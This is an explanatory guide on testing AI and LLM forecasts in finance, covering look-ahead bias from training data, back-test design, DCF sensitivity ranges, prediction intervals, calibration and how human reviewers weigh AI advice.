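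Another remedy is to hide the company's identity. The researchers removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls, but GPT-4o still identified every statement from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also named the furniture company Ethan Allen and the correct quarter from a passage of generic remarks about production delays and order backlogs. Even if the model had failed to name a company, that would not have proved that the masking worked, because the model might still have drawn on what it had learned about the industry or the period.

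Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that no choice of instructions can solve the problem. A correct answer for a past date could come from skill or from recall. A wrong answer is no more informative, since the model may be imitating a mistake that a forecaster of the time would have made. The problem extends to any task where hindsight would change an analyst's answer. Extracting a reported figure from a 2007 filing is usually safe, but listing the filing's main risks is not, because knowing about the 2008 crisis affects which risks look important.

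Alam and colleagues found what looks like a direct leak of later data into a model's forecasts. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to place itself in May 2021 and forecast inflation a year ahead. US inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, yet 17.5% of the model's answers gave a rate of 8.6%. The actual figure for May 2022 was 8.53%.

This casts doubt on some well-known early results. Quartz reported a study in which GPT-4 predicted the direction of company earnings with 60.4% accuracy, about 7 percentage points better than analysts. OpenAI had trained the model after most of those earnings became public, so the comparison can't show that it would beat analysts on future earnings.

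### Leaks through the prompt and the search tool

The wording of a request can inflate a back-test. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score the tone of earnings calls at S&P 500 companies from 2022 to 2024. Half the requests included an extra sentence saying that the score would help predict share returns. The researchers simulated buying the fifth of companies with the highest scores and betting against the fifth with the lowest. Before the model's training cut-off, the strategy gained 1.55% a month with the extra sentence and 1.07% without it. After the cut-off, it gained 2.27% with the sentence and 2.24% without it.

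The extra sentence apparently led the model to draw more on what had happened to the shares. Scores from both versions still predicted returns after the cut-off, which suggests they contained some real information, although that period covers little more than a year. A firm that uses an LLM to measure tone or risk should not tell the model what the scores are for, and should still test them on data from after the cut-off.

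A tool with web access can also find the answer during the test. *Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra searched for material about Tesla dated before 24 March 2026. The search returned a source dated 2 July that reported Tesla's second-quarter car deliveries. Web pages can lack a publication date or keep the old one after an update. The researchers therefore built a database of 3.43 million document versions, each stamped with the time it became available, and blocked the tested systems from everything after the chosen date. This keeps later documents out of the search, but it can't remove what a model learned in training.

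*DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of models trained only on text up to a chosen year, so they have no look-ahead bias when tested on later periods. However, the models are small, and a firm that back-tests one learns little about the much larger model it plans to buy.

An LLM should be tested on events after its training cut-off, preferably with live forecasts. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) asked an LLM to rate each Russell 1000 stock daily from April 2025 and saved the answers before anyone knew the returns. A live test can't be run for a past date, so a firm that may want to rely on an LLM next year should start saving the model's forecasts now.

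### From 3% to 8%

The asset manager back-tested its revenue tool on 500 forecasts, without giving it web access. The companies reported their results before the model's training cut-off for 400 of the forecasts and after it for the other 100. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Test cases | Forecasts | Tool's average error | Baseline's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut-off | 400 | 3% | 7% |
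| After the cut-off | 100 | 8% | 7% |
| After the cut-off, large companies only | 60 | 5% | 6% |
| After the cut-off, small companies only | 40 | 12.5% | 8.5% |

The manager wants forecasts of quarters that haven't happened yet, and only the last 100 of the 500 cases resemble that task. On those, the tool did slightly worse than last year's figure adjusted for growth. A supplier could still truthfully advertise the average error over all 500 forecasts, which is 4% compared with the baseline's 7%.

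The baseline's error was 7% in both periods, which suggests that the later period was no harder to forecast. The tool's 3% error in the earlier period does not necessarily reflect skill. If the model reproduced the reported figure exactly in 250 of the 400 earlier cases and forecast the other 150 with an average error of 8%, its overall average error would be 3%. A tool with a true forecasting error of 8% could therefore have produced the earlier result, and the manager has no way to separate the recalled answers from the forecasts.

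The 8% is uncertain. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of 100 errors has a standard error of about 1 point, and the true figure probably lies between 6% and 10%, which rules out 3%. The result gives the manager no reason to think the tool is better than the baseline, though it does not show that the tool is worse. If all 100 forecasts cover the same quarter, a single shock to the economy could have affected most of them, and the manager should wait for more quarters before deciding.

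Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that a small sample of later cases can fail to detect even a large drop in accuracy. A few later cases therefore can't serve as the check on a main result from a large early sample, although some testers use them that way. If there are enough later cases to be informative, they should be the main test.

### Valuing a company as at a past date

Hindsight can also distort a valuation. Courts and tax authorities often need a company's value on a date years ago, and under the International Valuation Standards the valuer may use only what was known or knowable on that date.

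Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a valuer is preparing a discounted cash flow as at 31 December 2021 and asks an LLM for the next year's inflation. Forecasts at the time were for 2.5%, but the LLM gives 8% because its training data include what happened next. If later growth and the discount rate stay the same, the higher figure raises every cash flow, and therefore the company's value, by about 5% (1.08 / 1.025), without any visible error in the spreadsheet.

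Cizinska and Neset (2026) examine this problem in *AI-Assisted Forecasts in Discounted Cash Flow Valuation*, using European consumer price inflation as the input. They compare a model with open access to information, one given only an instruction to reason as of the valuation date, and one restricted to a fixed pack of documents. The restricted model must link every factual claim to a source in the pack and report when the evidence is insufficient.

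*The Memorization Problem* gives strong reason to distrust the second approach, because the instructions it tested failed. Limiting what the model reads to a document pack doesn't remove what it absorbed in training, so its forecast may still contain hindsight. The pack's main benefit is that the valuer can check the forecast against it. If no document from 2021 supports an 8% assumption, the valuer can replace it with a forecast published at the time.

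### Where the errors fall

An average can hide a group of cases on which a tool is unusable. In the asset manager's test, the tool beat the baseline on large companies, with an error of 5% against 6%, but did much worse than the baseline on small ones. The manager should also check whether the errors run mostly in one direction, because errors that scatter both ways can't be corrected for. If the tool's forecasts for small companies averaged 9% below reported revenue, most of the 12.5% error is a consistent underestimate, and the manager could correct for it once another quarter had confirmed it.

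Researchers have found leanings of this kind in LLMs. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) measures models' preferences for stocks in four size groups and finds that they lean towards the largest companies. It attributes this to a "popularity effect", because the training data contain more and richer material on well-known firms. The CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026) warns that a small manufacturer with improving margins could get a cautious write-up simply because few people discuss it online. It also suggests that models may favour heavily traded stocks and those popular on social media, which is plausible, but it cites no test of either effect.

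A model that is cautious about obscure domestic companies can be optimistic about foreign ones. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cao and others in which US-trained models gave systematically more optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms, because of unequal training data. A reviewer who assumes that thin coverage always makes a model cautious would adjust those forecasts in the wrong direction.

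A tool that favours large companies may be right, since those companies may do well. It is biased if its forecasts for one group are repeatedly too high or too low, which users can discover only by comparing the forecasts with outcomes. The pattern also differs between tools. The University of York describes a neural network for long-term earnings growth that worked best on value stocks and on small and medium-sized firms, which analysts tend to follow less closely.

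LLMs also lean towards opinions in the documents they read. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave models analysts' reports and asked for an investment rating. When the analyst's real rating was replaced with a false one, the models adopted it in between 10% and 60% of cases, depending on the model. When the ratings were removed, the models predicted later share returns much less accurately. A firm can test its own tool with and without analysts' opinions in the input. If the tool is no longer accurate without them, it is mostly repeating the analysts.

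### How AI compares with analysts and economists now

The best live evidence covers economic statistics. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four LLMs with web search estimate 16 US indicators every hour until each official release, for periods from November 2025 to March 2026. The models could not have recalled the answers, because the answers did not exist yet. The researchers weighted each indicator by how strongly surprises in it have moved share prices, then scored the models from −1 to +1, where zero means doing as well as the economists' consensus that Bloomberg collects.

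GPT-5, the best of the four models, scored +0.004, a tie with the economists. The others fell somewhat short. The models did better than the consensus on production and housing, where new data arrive often, and worse on consumer demand and inflation. Three series (consumer prices, retail sales and the PCE price index) accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. The tie therefore gives a treasurer little reason to rely on GPT-5 for an inflation estimate.

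The way a firm sets up a model can matter as much as its choice of model. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared three arrangements of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A plain request scored −0.080, and adding a financial-analysis plug-in raised the score to −0.055, a difference that could be due to chance. A team of agents that included a separate verifier scored +0.020. It stayed closer to the consensus than the plain version and got the direction of the surprise right 54% of the time, compared with 38%. A test of one arrangement is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both use the same model.

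The evidence on companies is less favourable to AI. Jiang and colleagues gave 11 systems 86 equity research assignments, such as reconciling accounts, forecasting and recommending an investment. GPT-6 Astra came first with 68.1 out of 100, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 66.9, but it also did much of the marking, so this narrow lead means little. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.9 for gathering evidence but only 52.5 for forecasting and modelling. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a lower overall score but did best on the criteria that compared forecasts with actual outcomes. A firm that wants forecasts should therefore look at forecast results rather than a general ranking for financial research.

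One assignment was about AEP, an American electricity company. Its operating cash flow rose from $2.7 billion in the first half of 2025 to $3.4 billion in the first half of 2026, but its investment rose by more, so the gap it had to finance widened from $2.7 billion to $3.2 billion. Only five of the 11 systems earned full marks for the overall conclusion on funding.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, asked 24 AI agents and 55 people to build complete valuation models from three years of accounts. Senior analysts averaged 88.3 out of 100, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4, below all 12 senior analysts and 15 of the 18 juniors. Every agent was better at building the spreadsheet than at making the financial judgements in it, such as growth and discount rates. The agents had no internet access and at most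 30 minutes, so an agent with more time and better sources might do better.

The same study shows why valuations are hard to test. When two professionals valued the same company, their per-share figures typically differed by 25%, so a tool whose valuation differs from one analyst's by 20% may be no further off than a second analyst would be. Lu and colleagues dealt with this by checking the mechanical parts exactly, such as whether the balance sheet balances, and comparing most of the key assumptions with the range professionals use. A firm can do the same for private companies, whose true value it may never learn, but agreement with that range shows only that a figure is conventional.

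*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that AI forecasts became less accurate in one case when they were brought closer to analysts' forecasts. The study tested 13 fairly small open models on quarterly filings by US companies from 2001 to 2024, including forecasts of the next quarter's earnings per share. The models did not consistently beat individual analysts, even though many of the results they were forecasting probably predate their training. When the models were told to start from the analysts' average and adjust it, 59.5% of their forecasts fell within the analysts' range, up from 41.1%, but the average error against actual earnings rose. Stronger models might do better, and none of these comparisons covers property values or loan defaults.

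### Setting limits and watching for decline

A test result is useful when it changes how the firm lets staff use the tool. The asset manager could bar its revenue tool for small companies and permit it as a second opinion for large ones. An advantage of one percentage point across 60 forecasts could be luck, so the manager might make this permission provisional and review it after two more quarters. A bank may need to use a model before finishing validation. In that case, SR 26-2 suggests telling users about the model's limitations and restricting or closely monitoring its use in the meantime.

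The manager also needs a rule for when to re-examine the tool. If errors on large companies average 5% with a standard deviation of 6 points, chance alone will not usually push the average for 60 companies above about 6.5%. A quarterly average above that level justifies an investigation, and so does a worse result than the baseline for two quarters in a row. The comparison with the baseline matters because the tool's error can rise in a turbulent quarter without any fault in the tool. These checks assess the tool's record over many cases, and checking a single forecast before using it is a separate task.

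The supplier of an LLM product can replace the underlying model without changing the product's name or screens. The new model will often have a later training cut-off, so the 100 clean test cases may now be in its training data, and the manager can't reuse them to show that the new version is better. The manager needs forecasts of results that companies publish after the new cut-off, which is another reason to save every forecast with its date and model version.

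### What banks have to work out for LLMs

Under SR 26-2, banks decide what controls to apply to generative and agentic AI, using their existing risk management as a guide. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced plans for a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including these systems. Such a request gathers comments without setting expectations, so banks can't wait for it before deciding how to test the tools they already have.

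A bank first has to decide what counts as the model. A regression is a formula, but the result from an LLM tool can depend on the LLM, the wording of the request, the search engine and the number of agents. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) documents that different LLMs can turn the same passage into different measurements. The safest approach is to test the whole setup as staff will use it, and to test it again when any part changes.

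The bank also needs a cut-off date it can trust. OpenAI gave April 2023 as the limit of GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge when it announced the model, but its later documentation indicated December 2023. Where a supplier's dates conflict, the bank should count only cases dated after the latest of them. If a supplier won't give a date, the bank can still test the tool on forecasts it saves from now on.

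## Turning a single figure into a range with stated assumptions

Testing shows how large a tool's errors usually are, but each new output is still a single figure. Before using it, the reviewer needs to know which assumptions the figure depends on and how far the true value could plausibly be from it. The reviewer can get a range for a DCF by recalculating the value under different assumptions, and for a property value or an earnings forecast by applying the tool's past errors to the new estimate. A probability of default already expresses uncertainty, but it is easier to judge as a number of borrowers and an amount of money.

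### Varying the assumptions in a DCF

If a company's cash flow grows at the same rate for ever, each discounted cash flow is (1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*) times the one before, where *g* is the growth rate and *r* the discount rate. The whole sum then reduces to a short formula:

value = cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

The cash flow is next year's, and the formula works only if the discount rate is higher than the growth rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent values a company at £166.7 million. Its spreadsheet assumes a cash flow of £10 million, a discount rate of 9% and growth of 3%, so the value is 10 / 0.06. The reviewer moves each rate by one percentage point and gets these values, in millions of pounds:

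| | Growth 2% | Growth 3% | Growth 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate 8% | 166.7 | 200.0 | 250.0 |
| Discount rate 9% | 142.9 | 166.7 | 200.0 |
| Discount rate 10% | 125.0 | 142.9 | 166.7 |

Changing each assumption by no more than one percentage point gives a range of £125 million to £250 million. The range extends twice as far above the original figure as below it because the value rises faster and faster as the gap between the two rates narrows. Raising the growth rate by 1.2 percentage points would produce the 25% difference that Lu and colleagues typically found between two professionals.

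This range shows how the value changes if the assumptions change, but not how likely those changes are. The extremes of £125 million and £250 million require both rates to be wrong in opposite directions. If higher inflation raised both rates by a point, the value would stay at £166.7 million. The reviewer therefore has to decide which combinations of rates are realistic, and say why, before reporting a range.

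The cash flow is uncertain too, and a figure 10% lower would reduce every value in the table by 10%. But with the original assumptions, about 75% of the company's value comes from cash flows after the fifth year, so several pages from an AI agent about the next five years would support only about a quarter of the valuation.

The reviewer can also work backwards from a price. If the seller wants £200 million, the discount rate must exceed the growth rate by five percentage points to justify it, such as a 9% discount rate with 4% growth for ever. The growth assumption is easier to challenge than the price, because a company that always outgrew the economy would eventually become larger than the economy. To show the reader which assumption to question, the analyst could write in a memo "about £167 million if cash flow grows by 3% a year for ever, and £143 million if it grows by 2%".

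### Building an interval from past errors

A property model usually has a long record of estimates and sale prices, so the reviewer can use a prediction interval, which is a range that should contain the true outcome with a stated probability. To build one, the firm calculates the error for each sale in its back-test as the sale price minus the estimate, divided by the estimate. It then finds the 10th and 90th percentiles of these errors.

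Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two percentiles are −12% and +15%, and the model values a house at £400,000. The interval runs from £352,000 (400,000 × 0.88) to £460,000 (400,000 × 1.15). It is an 80% interval because 80% of past errors fell between the two percentiles.

The reviewer needs to check how the supplier defines an error. Some suppliers measure the estimate against the sale price, so +15% means the estimate was too high. The same two percentiles would then give an interval of about £348,000 to £455,000.

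Statisticians call the formal version of this method conformal prediction. *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues, 2023) applied it to 26,362 apartment sales in Oslo. The researchers trained a model on a third of the sales, measured its errors on another third and tested the intervals on the rest. The model's estimates were within 10% of the price for 71% of apartments. Even so, the narrowest 90% intervals were typically about 32% of the sale price wide, or £128,000 for a £400,000 home.

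Conformal prediction works with any model. If the new property resembles the ones that supplied the errors, the method guarantees the stated coverage on average, but not for every type of property. In Oslo, the simplest intervals were too wide in some areas and too narrow in others. Hjort and colleagues got more even results by calculating the errors separately for each district, or by giving more weight to nearby sales. A lender could also calculate errors separately for flats and houses, or for cheap and expensive homes, if it has enough sales of each.

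The interval is also unreliable if it comes from few sales. An 80% interval built from 50 sales could cover between about 69% and 90% of new cases, according to a formula from Hjort and colleagues. With 1,000 sales, the true coverage should be within about 2.5 percentage points of 80%. Neither calculation allows for a change in the market. Hjort and colleagues divided their sales at random rather than by date, so they did not test how the intervals would perform after prices had moved.

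The same method applies to earnings and revenue forecasts, but changes over time are a bigger problem for them. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (Qu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) extends the method to forecasts that average several models. It proves that the coverage is exact for data such as a set of similar houses. For time series, the coverage is only approximate, and only in long samples from a series that keeps behaving in the same way. An interval built from the errors of eight calm quarters will probably be too narrow in a recession.

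Sometimes the reviewer needs the chance of a particular outcome rather than an interval. In the earlier office example, the committee needs the chance that the building is worth at least 6.7% less than the model's figure, which would breach the lender's limit. If 16 of the lender's 50 test sales were at least that far below the model's estimate, the chance is about 32%. With so few sales, the true chance could be between about 20% and 46%, but even 20% would be much more informative to the committee than "within policy".

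### From a default probability to an expected loss

A 4% probability of default means that about 40 of 1,000 similar borrowers should default within the stated period. The lender can convert this into money with a second formula:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost after a default × amount owed

Suppose each borrower owes £10,000, the period is one year, and the lender loses 45% of the debt when a borrower defaults. These numbers are also invented. The expected loss is 0.04 × 0.45 × £10,000 = £180 per loan, or £180,000 for all 1,000. The £180 is an average, since the lender loses nothing on about 960 loans and £4,500 on each of the other 40 or so.

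If the borrowers default independently, chance alone will usually put the total loss between £126,000 and £234,000. The 4% default rate could also be wrong. In a recession, more borrowers default and the lender recovers less from each. With a default rate of 6% and a loss of 60% of the debt on each default, the expected loss doubles to £360 per loan.

The loan officer's decision depends on how the expected loss compares with what the loan earns. If each loan brings in £250 after funding and running costs but before defaults, and each default loses £4,500, the lender breaks even at a default probability of 250 / 4,500, or about 5.6%. A 4% estimate leaves an expected profit of £70 per loan, but the lender would expect to lose money if the estimate were more than about 1.6 percentage points too low. An officer who sees both the estimate and the break-even point can judge whether a doubtful fact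 about the borrower could change the decision.

### Checking calibration

These calculations assume that the model is calibrated, which means that events it gives a 4% chance happen about 4% of the time. A back-test of all the loans together can hide errors that cancel out, so the lender also needs to compare expected with actual defaults at each level of predicted probability. The lender in this invented example has records for 7,000 borrowers:

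| Predicted probability | Borrowers | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 40 | 62 | 1.6% |
| 4% | 2,000 | 80 | 84 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 73 | 7.3% |
| All | 7,000 | 220 | 219 | 3.1% |

The total is almost exactly right, but the model understates the risk of the safest borrowers and overstates that of the riskiest. If defaults are independent, the differences are too large to be explained by chance. A lender that used these probabilities to price loans would charge the safest borrowers too little and the riskiest too much. The model still ranks the groups correctly, so the lender can keep it and replace the predicted rates with the actual ones. It can then check the new rates on later loans. The lender can also use the same table to convert a score such as 620, which isn't a probability, into a default rate.

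Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave every borrower a 3.1% chance of default would match the total in the table, but the loan officer couldn't use it to tell which borrowers were riskier.

For prediction intervals, the equivalent check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside. An 80% interval should contain about 80% of outcomes, with roughly equal numbers of misses above and below. A supplier can get high coverage from uselessly wide intervals, so the firm also needs to consider width. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses a version of the interval score, which combines coverage and width. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval.

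Suppose a second supplier gives the £400,000 house an 80% interval of £380,000 to £420,000. Lower scores are better. If the house sells for £410,000, the new interval scores 40,000 and the earlier, wider one scores 108,000. If it sells for £340,000, the new interval scores 440,000 and the wider one 228,000. Over many sales, the supplier with the lower average score has the better intervals.

### Ranges that an LLM writes itself

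An LLM will readily generate a range or a confidence level such as 90%, but it generates these the same way as the rest of its answer. A property model's interval is based on a count of past errors, whereas an LLM's range has no such basis unless someone has tested it.

When researchers test such ranges, they usually find them too narrow. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, about a quarter of them on business, finance and technology. The outcomes became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended, and the models could search a collection of earlier news articles. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave intervals that contained 79.1% of outcomes, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for the worst model. A reviewer using GPT-5.4's intervals would have seen about one outcome in four fall outside them,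 rather than the one in ten that a 90% interval implies.

The models did worst on large numbers. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. The models also did worse when the request didn't name a confidence level, and GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2%. A reviewer who wants a range should therefore ask for "a 90% interval" rather than "a likely range", although no model reached 90% coverage even then.

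The ranges are still somewhat informative, because all the models gave wider intervals, relative to the size of the answer, on questions where their estimates were less accurate. Newer models generally did better than earlier ones from the same company, so the models now on sale may come closer to 90%. A firm can check this by saving a model's intervals and counting how many contain the outcome.

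Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found a larger gap when models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Intervals that should have contained 99% of the answers contained 65%. They suggest that models behave as if the unlikely values at either end of the distribution did not exist. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated statements of confidence to a small set of components inside the models it examined, and adjusting those components made the statements more accurate. Most finance firms use LLMs through a supplier's service and can't make such adjustments.

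Professionals can use a model's past errors to correct its ranges without changing the model. Epstein and colleagues did this and restored coverage to 99%. In an invented example, an asset manager has saved 100 revenue forecasts from an LLM, and its 90% ranges contained only 68 of the outcomes. The manager finds that extending both ends of each range by 6% of the midpoint would have captured 90 of them. If the next range is £480 million to £520 million, the manager widens it to £450 million to £550 million. The manager would need to check the adjustment on new forecasts and recalculate it whenever the model changed.

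### A simpler signal for loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found that loan specialists made better decisions when they were given less detail about risk. Coarsening means replacing a detailed score with a few categories, and "calibrated" here means that the designer calculates where to put the boundaries between them.

The experiment involved 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. They read simplified versions of real loan applications, with details such as income, time in employment and credit scores, and approved or refused each one. The researchers knew which borrowers had repaid on time and paid a bonus of 10 cents for each correct decision. After a practice round, every specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they had no AI, and in another they saw the AI's estimate,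 from 0 to 100, of the chance that the applicant would repay. In the other three they learned only whether that estimate was above a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and full AI score | 69.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
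| Application and whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

The signal with a cut-off of 50 raised accuracy by 6 points over no AI and by 4 points over the full score. Adjusting for differences between the applications reduced the advantage over the full score to about 3 points, which was still statistically significant. The full score's advantage over no AI could have been due to chance. Specialists took 43 seconds per application with the simpler signal, about 3 seconds less than with the full score.

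The simpler signal worked because specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application and too little to the AI. Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant has a 45% chance of repaying and the AI's score is 58. A score of 58 looks like a weak endorsement, so the specialist may still refuse. The message "above 50" also covers applicants who score 80 or 95, so it looks like stronger evidence and the specialist is more likely to approve. Most of the improvement came from approving good borrowers whom the specialists would otherwise have refused. However, an applicant who scores 95 gets the same message as one who scores 51, so a specialist with a strong doubt might refuse the first applicant when the full score would have changed their mind.

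The position of the cut-off matters because the message works as a recommendation. The bonus treated both kinds of mistake equally, so the best policy was to approve anyone more likely than not to repay. With a cut-off of 70, applicants who scored between 50 and 70 got a discouraging message although the specialist should have approved them. With a cut-off of 30, some applicants the specialist should have refused got an encouraging message. In real lending, a default usually costs much more than a good loan earns. For the £10,000 loans above, the right cut-off would be a 94.4% chance of repayment, because the break-even default probability is 5.6%.

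The AI had all the information the specialists had, and more. Following its score alone would have led to the correct decision 82% of the time, so the simpler signal closed only about a third of the gap between the full-score condition and the AI. A lender in that position would do better to automate, if the law and its own policy allow it. The experiment is therefore most relevant to cases where a person has to decide but knows nothing useful that the model doesn't.

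Dreyfuss and Hoong also predicted from the first experiment's data that choosing a different cut-off for each specialist would add another 2.5 points. They registered a follow-up trial, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, to test the idea with loan underwriters.

### When more detail helps

A larger experiment found no advantage in replacing an exact probability with a simpler signal. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), members of the public judged whether statements were true, with or without help from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They were right 68.9% of the time without AI, 72.3% with the AI's exact probability and 72.5% with a signal that had only three levels. The difference between the last two could easily be chance. Participants saw the three levels as probabilities of 24%, 57% and 81%, so they still had a number to work with.

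These participants could search the web and the AI could not, so they had information to add. The best arrangement automated the judgements on which the AI was confident and showed people the AI's exact probability for the uncertain ones. It was 74.9% accurate, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. Showing the probability made almost no difference, since accuracy was 74.7% when people judged the uncertain statements without AI.

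Agarwal and colleagues also explain when showing a less precise AI score could improve decisions. People may put in less effort when the AI seems sure, and participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. Showing the exact probability was still worthwhile in that experiment, but a vaguer figure could lead to better decisions if a precise one made people put in much less effort. People may also discount the AI most when its score is extreme. If so, grouping the high scores together and the low scores together could help.

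Reviewers may simplify a figure that is hard to interpret. Graeber, Roth and Sammon (2026), in *Coarse categories in a complex world*, studied how share prices respond to earnings announcements. The prices of hard-to-value companies reacted more as though investors had sorted the news into broad categories, and experiments with individual investors supported this explanation. An analyst may likewise reduce a complicated forecast to "good" or "bad", even though nobody has calculated the boundary between the two.

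The right amount of detail depends on the decision and on what the reviewer can add. A loan officer who only approves or refuses loans, and who has little information beyond the model's, may do best with a message saying whether the applicant's risk is above or below the break-even point. Someone who sets the interest rate needs the estimated probability of default, because a borrower at 1% should pay less than one at 5%. A valuer who has found a failing roof needs the model's estimate, its interval and its assumptions to work out whether the estimate already reflects the roof's condition.

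Neither experiment tested prediction intervals, so they provide no direct evidence that a mortgage officer would decide better with "£352,000 to £460,000" than with "£400,000". A lender can test this on past applications with known outcomes. It could give some officers the single figure, others the interval, and a third group the chance that the loan exceeds its limit, then compare their decisions with what happened.

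## Forming an independent view and combining it with the output

A reviewer's own estimate can improve on an AI output only if the two make different mistakes, so it matters whether the reviewer forms a view before or after seeing the output. In the earlier office example, anchoring on the model's £4.0 million moved the valuer's figure from £3.5 million to £3.8 million. A committee that receives £3.8 million and £4.0 million will probably think the valuer has confirmed the model's figure. If it received £3.5 million and £4.0 million, it would ask about the difference and learn about the failing roof.

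### Three orders of work

A firm can have the reviewer record an estimate before seeing the output, show the output from the start, or release it only when the reviewer asks. Most experiments comparing these approaches come from outside finance.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024), summarising earlier experiments, reports that people who see the AI output from the start decide faster and feel more confident, but are more prone to rely too heavily on it. They may also stop admitting that they are unsure, and in a valuation firm that admission often prompts someone to inspect the building. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to judge about 35% of the time without AI advice and about 1% of the time with it. With the advice, paying participants for accuracy raised the rate only to 7%.

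In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested whether it matters when people see an AI's answer. They had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds afterwards. They took no longer overall. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its answers from the start could have become much more accurate, but they improved very little because they also followed its mistakes.

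The closest evidence from finance comes from a small-business lender in Colombia. Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Incentive Effect of IT*, randomly varied when the lender's credit committees saw a new credit score. For some applications, the committee saw the score before its discussion. For others, it recorded an interim decision before seeing the score, and for a control group, it never saw the score. In the control group, committees spent an average of 4.7 minutes per application and failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications. The score cut those failures by about 40% and added about 46 seconds per application, mostly on the difficult ones. Committees took slightly longer when they decided first than when they saw the score first, but the difference could be due to chance.

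When committees decided first, 75% of the improvement came before they saw the score. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that knowing every member would see the score gave committees a reason to work harder on the application. The committees took their interim decisions seriously. After seeing the score, they never reversed a refusal, and they referred a loan they had already decided on to a manager only once. The experiment shows that recording a view first takes little time, but not that it makes lending more accurate, because the score had no effect on the default rate.

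*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways to make people think for themselves: showing the AI's output only on request, asking for a decision first, and imposing a 30-second wait. Fogliato and colleagues, reviewing this research, report that AI on request and deliberate delays reduced reliance on the AI and improved performance, but took more time. A reviewer who is confident but wrong also has no reason to ask for the AI's output. People can also be selective in what they request. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found that participants in a lending experiment whose bonuses depended on repayment sought the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women and non-White borrowers.

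For most valuations and forecasts, reviewers should make their own estimate before seeing the AI's. This adds little time if they would have studied the case anyway. When a full estimate takes days, as with a company valuation, they can at least write down the growth and discount rates they expect before opening the AI's spreadsheet. Reviewers can see the AI's output from the start in routine cases where they have little to add, but the firm should then consider whether those cases need a reviewer.

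### Measuring how far reviewers move

A reviewer who goes first may then cling to the initial estimate. Researchers measure how far people move towards the AI with the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (AI output − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the reviewer kept the initial estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the output. If the valuer had recorded £3.5 million before seeing the model's £4.0 million and then settled on £3.8 million, the weight would be 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

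To calculate it, a firm needs to save three figures for each case: the reviewer's initial estimate, the AI's output and the final decision. These match the stages of the standard experiment described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). The firm's software should lock the initial estimate before releasing the output, because reviewers might otherwise edit their estimate to look closer to the AI's.

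Small gaps between the two estimates distort the measure. Suppose a valuer starts at £3.98 million, sees the model's £4.0 million, then remembers the roof and finishes at £3.9 million. The weight on the model's estimate is −4, and one such case can greatly distort an average. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, dealt with this by excluding gaps of less than five units and limiting the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. The average weight was 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds, in data from an earlier experiment, that people responded similarly to advice labelled as human or AI.

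A pooled regression of the forecasts in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* gave a weight of 0.55 for both sources, because pooling gives more influence to cases with large gaps. For example, a reviewer who moves £300,000 towards the output when the gap is £500,000, and £10,000 when the gap is £50,000, has an average weight of 0.4 but a pooled weight of about 0.6. The pooled figure is usually more useful to a lender, since large disagreements are most likely to change a decision.

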